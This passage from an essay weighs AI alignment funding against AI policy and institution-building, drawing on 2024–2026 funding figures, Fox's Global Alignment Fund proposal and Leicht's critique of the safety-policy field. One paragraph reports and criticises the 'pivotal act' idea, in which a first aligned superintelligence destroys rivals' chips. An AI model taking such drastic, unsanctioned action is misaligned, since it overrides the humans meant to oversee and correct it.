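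One foundation alone now expects to commit more than that. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million for technical safety, security and field-building in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The 2026 figure includes $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. These categories are broader than Fox's, and some grants cover several years, so the comparison exaggerates the growth. The foundation gives no separate total for AI policy. It has also committed more than $150 million in 2026 to biosecurity, much of which could count as resilience.

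The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists the main philanthropic funders as of mid-2026:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff working on AI safety grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | 8 |

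Including smaller funders, the expected total for 2026 is about $1.8 billion. Many of the figures are guesses. The estimate for Longview, for instance, doubles what it moved in the first half of the year. Some money also appears twice because one funder gives it to another. The bulletin doesn't divide the money between technical work and governance, so nobody can use it to show that either side gets too little.

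The biggest gap in the spending data is what companies themselves spend on safety. Assuming they employ 300 safety researchers in total, at $1 million each per year including computing, they would spend $300 million a year. The total could be several times higher if safety experiments use a lot of computing, but companies don't report computing for safety separately.

Governments fund both technical alignment and institution-building. The UK-led Alignment Project awarded about £27 million to some 60 research projects in its first round. Canada's contribution is much smaller, with four Canadian projects set to receive up to $165,000 a year each (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI law, had about 50 staff in 2025.

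Election spending counts as institution-building, and supporters of AI regulation no longer spend less on it than their opponents. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, which Amodei and other safety advocates fund, spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation, spent at least $54 million. Still, in August alone, Coefficient Giving committed more than five times Public First's total to technical safety, security and field-building.

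### Moving people and copying results

Money moves between the two sides more easily than people do. A researcher who studies the inner workings of models may be a poor lobbyist, and most lobbyists couldn't do the research. In the example where safety requires both, a point gained for institutions is worth twice as much as one gained for alignment, so a researcher should switch only if they would be at least half as effective in policy work. Others can keep their jobs and donate to policy groups. Students can choose more freely, but they have to guess what the field will lack when they finish, since a gap that is obvious today may have closed by then. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which traces the field from 2005 to mid-2026, found that money and research attention rarely coincide and one tends to follow the other by years.

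Alignment results are easier to copy than laws. Once researchers publish a training method, a developer in any country can use it, whereas a law mostly applies only where it was passed, and each of the fifty American states may need its own. This is an advantage when many companies can build powerful systems, but developers still have to want to use the method, and it may not suit a different kind of AI. Companies can also keep their best methods secret. Laws do spread to some extent, because legislators borrow from one another and a company may find it cheaper to follow one strict rule everywhere.

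Institution-building usually needs an earlier start than alignment research. Laws can take years to come into force, as the EU's has, and new organisations need time to hire people and make plans. Coefficient Giving says that money its grantees receive today is therefore worth more than money they receive in two years. Drafting can begin before politicians are ready to pass a law. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht predicted that American politicians would go into 2027 wanting to act on AI, but said these politicians didn't yet know which policies to ask for. A well-tested draft would help them and costs far less than an election campaign. Some alignment research has long lead times too. If progress depends on new theory, funding that work only after a dangerous system appears would be too late.

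Chen and colleagues' AI research agents cost far less than human researchers and did better on well-defined problems. If this continues, a dollar spent on technical work will buy much more, while another human researcher will add less on the problems agents can handle. It could then make sense to spend more money on computing for alignment but send more people into policy, or into the alignment problems that nobody knows how to measure. AI can also draft bills, but legislative committees still have limited time, and their members want to hear from voters.

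### Fox's case for alignment while policy is stuck

Fox thought governments should spend much more on alignment because they were unlikely to pass strong safety laws. When he wrote, polls showed that Americans preferred safe development to a race, but few cared enough to make politicians act. Research funding seemed easier to agree on because it was cheap, people in both parties wanted to prevent cyberattacks and engineered pandemics, and countries without leading AI companies could take part.

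Fox proposed a Global Alignment Fund. Eleven countries had set up AI safety institutes or promised to, and he calculated that 1 per cent of their public research budgets would raise world spending on alignment almost tenfold. He defines alignment broadly, to include ways to control a system that may not be trustworthy. He doesn't assume that alignment is solvable, and argues that if a large, serious effort failed, policymakers would learn something they needed to know.

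The recommendation depends on policy being blocked and alignment being short of money, and both are less true now. Fox expected a "wake-up moment" within one to three years, and several events in 2026 could qualify. AI mattered to many voters in November's midterms, and Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members have since joined a new cross-party caucus on AI safety. A divided government may still fail to pass a federal law, but advocates can now get lawmakers to listen.

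Fox's own account also gives a reason not to postpone policy. He warned that while public attention was low, companies would make themselves harder to regulate, for instance by becoming essential to the economy and the armed forces. If he is right, each year without rules makes later rules harder to pass, however well the research goes.

Fox's call for public money has held up better than the rest of his proposal. Private funding has grown enormously, but much of it depends on the value of the companies that researchers may need to criticise. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents, and that the next wave of donations depends on AI companies selling shares. A fall in AI stocks could shrink independent investigators' budgets just as developers cut their own safety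 work. Tax revenue would fall less sharply, but governments have so far supplied only a tiny fraction of what Fox proposed.

### If one safe system doesn't stop the next

Some people would put regulation first even if politics stayed difficult. *Is AI Alignment Enough?* argues that building an aligned AI doesn't stop anyone else from building an unaligned one, as in dynomight's story of the sloppy neighbour. Safety therefore depends on what the essay calls "human alignment", meaning that nobody builds an AI able to kill a billion people until someone can prove it safe. If people achieve that, they can take as long as they like to solve the technical problem.

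Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, suggested a way around this, which he called a pivotal act. The first aligned superintelligence would do something drastic to stop all the others, such as destroying the chips they need. *Is AI Alignment Enough?* argues that this would just be coordinating humanity by force.

In the invented example, this argument implies that the chance of a good outcome equals the 30 per cent chance that institutions succeed. Raising that chance by ten points would make a good outcome ten points more likely, and better alignment would add nothing. That follows only if aligned systems can't protect people from unaligned ones, for example by finding weaknesses in software first or spotting a secret project. Nobody knows whether defence will keep up with attack when both sides have very capable AI, so the argument goes too far in giving alignment no value.

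The ban, which does not exist at present, would also have to work everywhere for as long as the danger lasted. If it had a 98 per cent chance of holding each year, its chance of holding for 30 years would be about 55 per cent. Alignment research could shorten the time the ban had to last, and without such research nobody could prove a system safe and lift the ban.

The essay, written by someone born in the Soviet Union, warns that achieving worldwide coordination at the necessary speed could turn out worse than extinction, and that people might come to hate AI safety as many in Eastern Europe hate communism. A regulation-first strategy therefore needs institutions that people accept and can correct, and building those takes longer than writing a prohibition.

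Another essay, *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?*, argues that there is little conflict between the two goals and that the community can pursue both. That is fair where they draw on different resources. For example, a research grant takes up very little of a legislator's time. It is less true for people who could do either job well and for donors with a fixed budget.

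### Leicht's warning about the policy field

Donors who decide to support institutions may still have trouble doing it well. In *The Flood*, an essay from the summer of 2026, Leicht expected employees of AI companies to become very rich when the companies went public, and to spend some of the money on politics. He thought only a handful of safety groups in Washington were ready to receive it, and that they followed much the same strategy. The new donors might give these groups more than they could use, which would alarm opponents, or give nothing.

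Leicht's main example is a draft bill by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would have applied the strongest state rules for advanced AI nationally and given the federal testing centre more money. In return, it would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against Trahan that were mainly about child protection and violence, with little about safety. Leicht, who says he liked the draft, thinks other politicians will have learned that proposing an unusual compromise gets them attacked. He wants new organisations that could support such a compromise and talk to politicians and donors the present groups don't reach.

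The groups he criticises bet that waiting would bring better terms, and so far some evidence supports them. The same two sponsors later introduced the FRONTIER Act, and Trahan's November changes to it would leave stronger state laws in place. They would also add audits of AI that helps build its successors, according to Lau and colleagues. But Obernolte hasn't agreed to these changes, and a bill without Republican support may never become law. If it fails, the groups will have lost the cross-party deal without getting their better terms into law.

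The elections give mixed evidence about the danger of concentrated spending. Public First backed 17 candidates for Congress, and 10 won. Leading the Future backed 48, and 41 won, but many of its candidates were in safe seats. In a New York primary, Public First spent $15 million to support Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Leading the Future spent $8 million on the other side, and Bores lost. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI-funded political groups changed tactics after a backlash from both parties. This supports Leicht's view that conspicuous spending can hurt the cause it is meant to help, though winning groups on both sides will probably conclude that they should raise more.

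His advice depends on the money arriving and on the policy field still being too narrow to use it. The first condition is close to being met. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and that its seven founders' pledges were worth $112 billion at the offering price. But forecasts of $37 billion to $40 billion a year in new giving from AI wealth cover every cause from malaria to animal welfare, and they depend on share prices staying high. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* reports that the company's charitable fund won't pay for lobbying or political donations, so political work will rely heavily on what individual founders and employees choose to give.

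It is harder to judge whether the field is still too narrow, since the new House caucus and Coefficient Giving's recent hiring for AI policy in Washington are only a start. Leicht's case for preparing early still applies. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so anyone who wants to offer them a different kind of policy organisation has a few months to build it.
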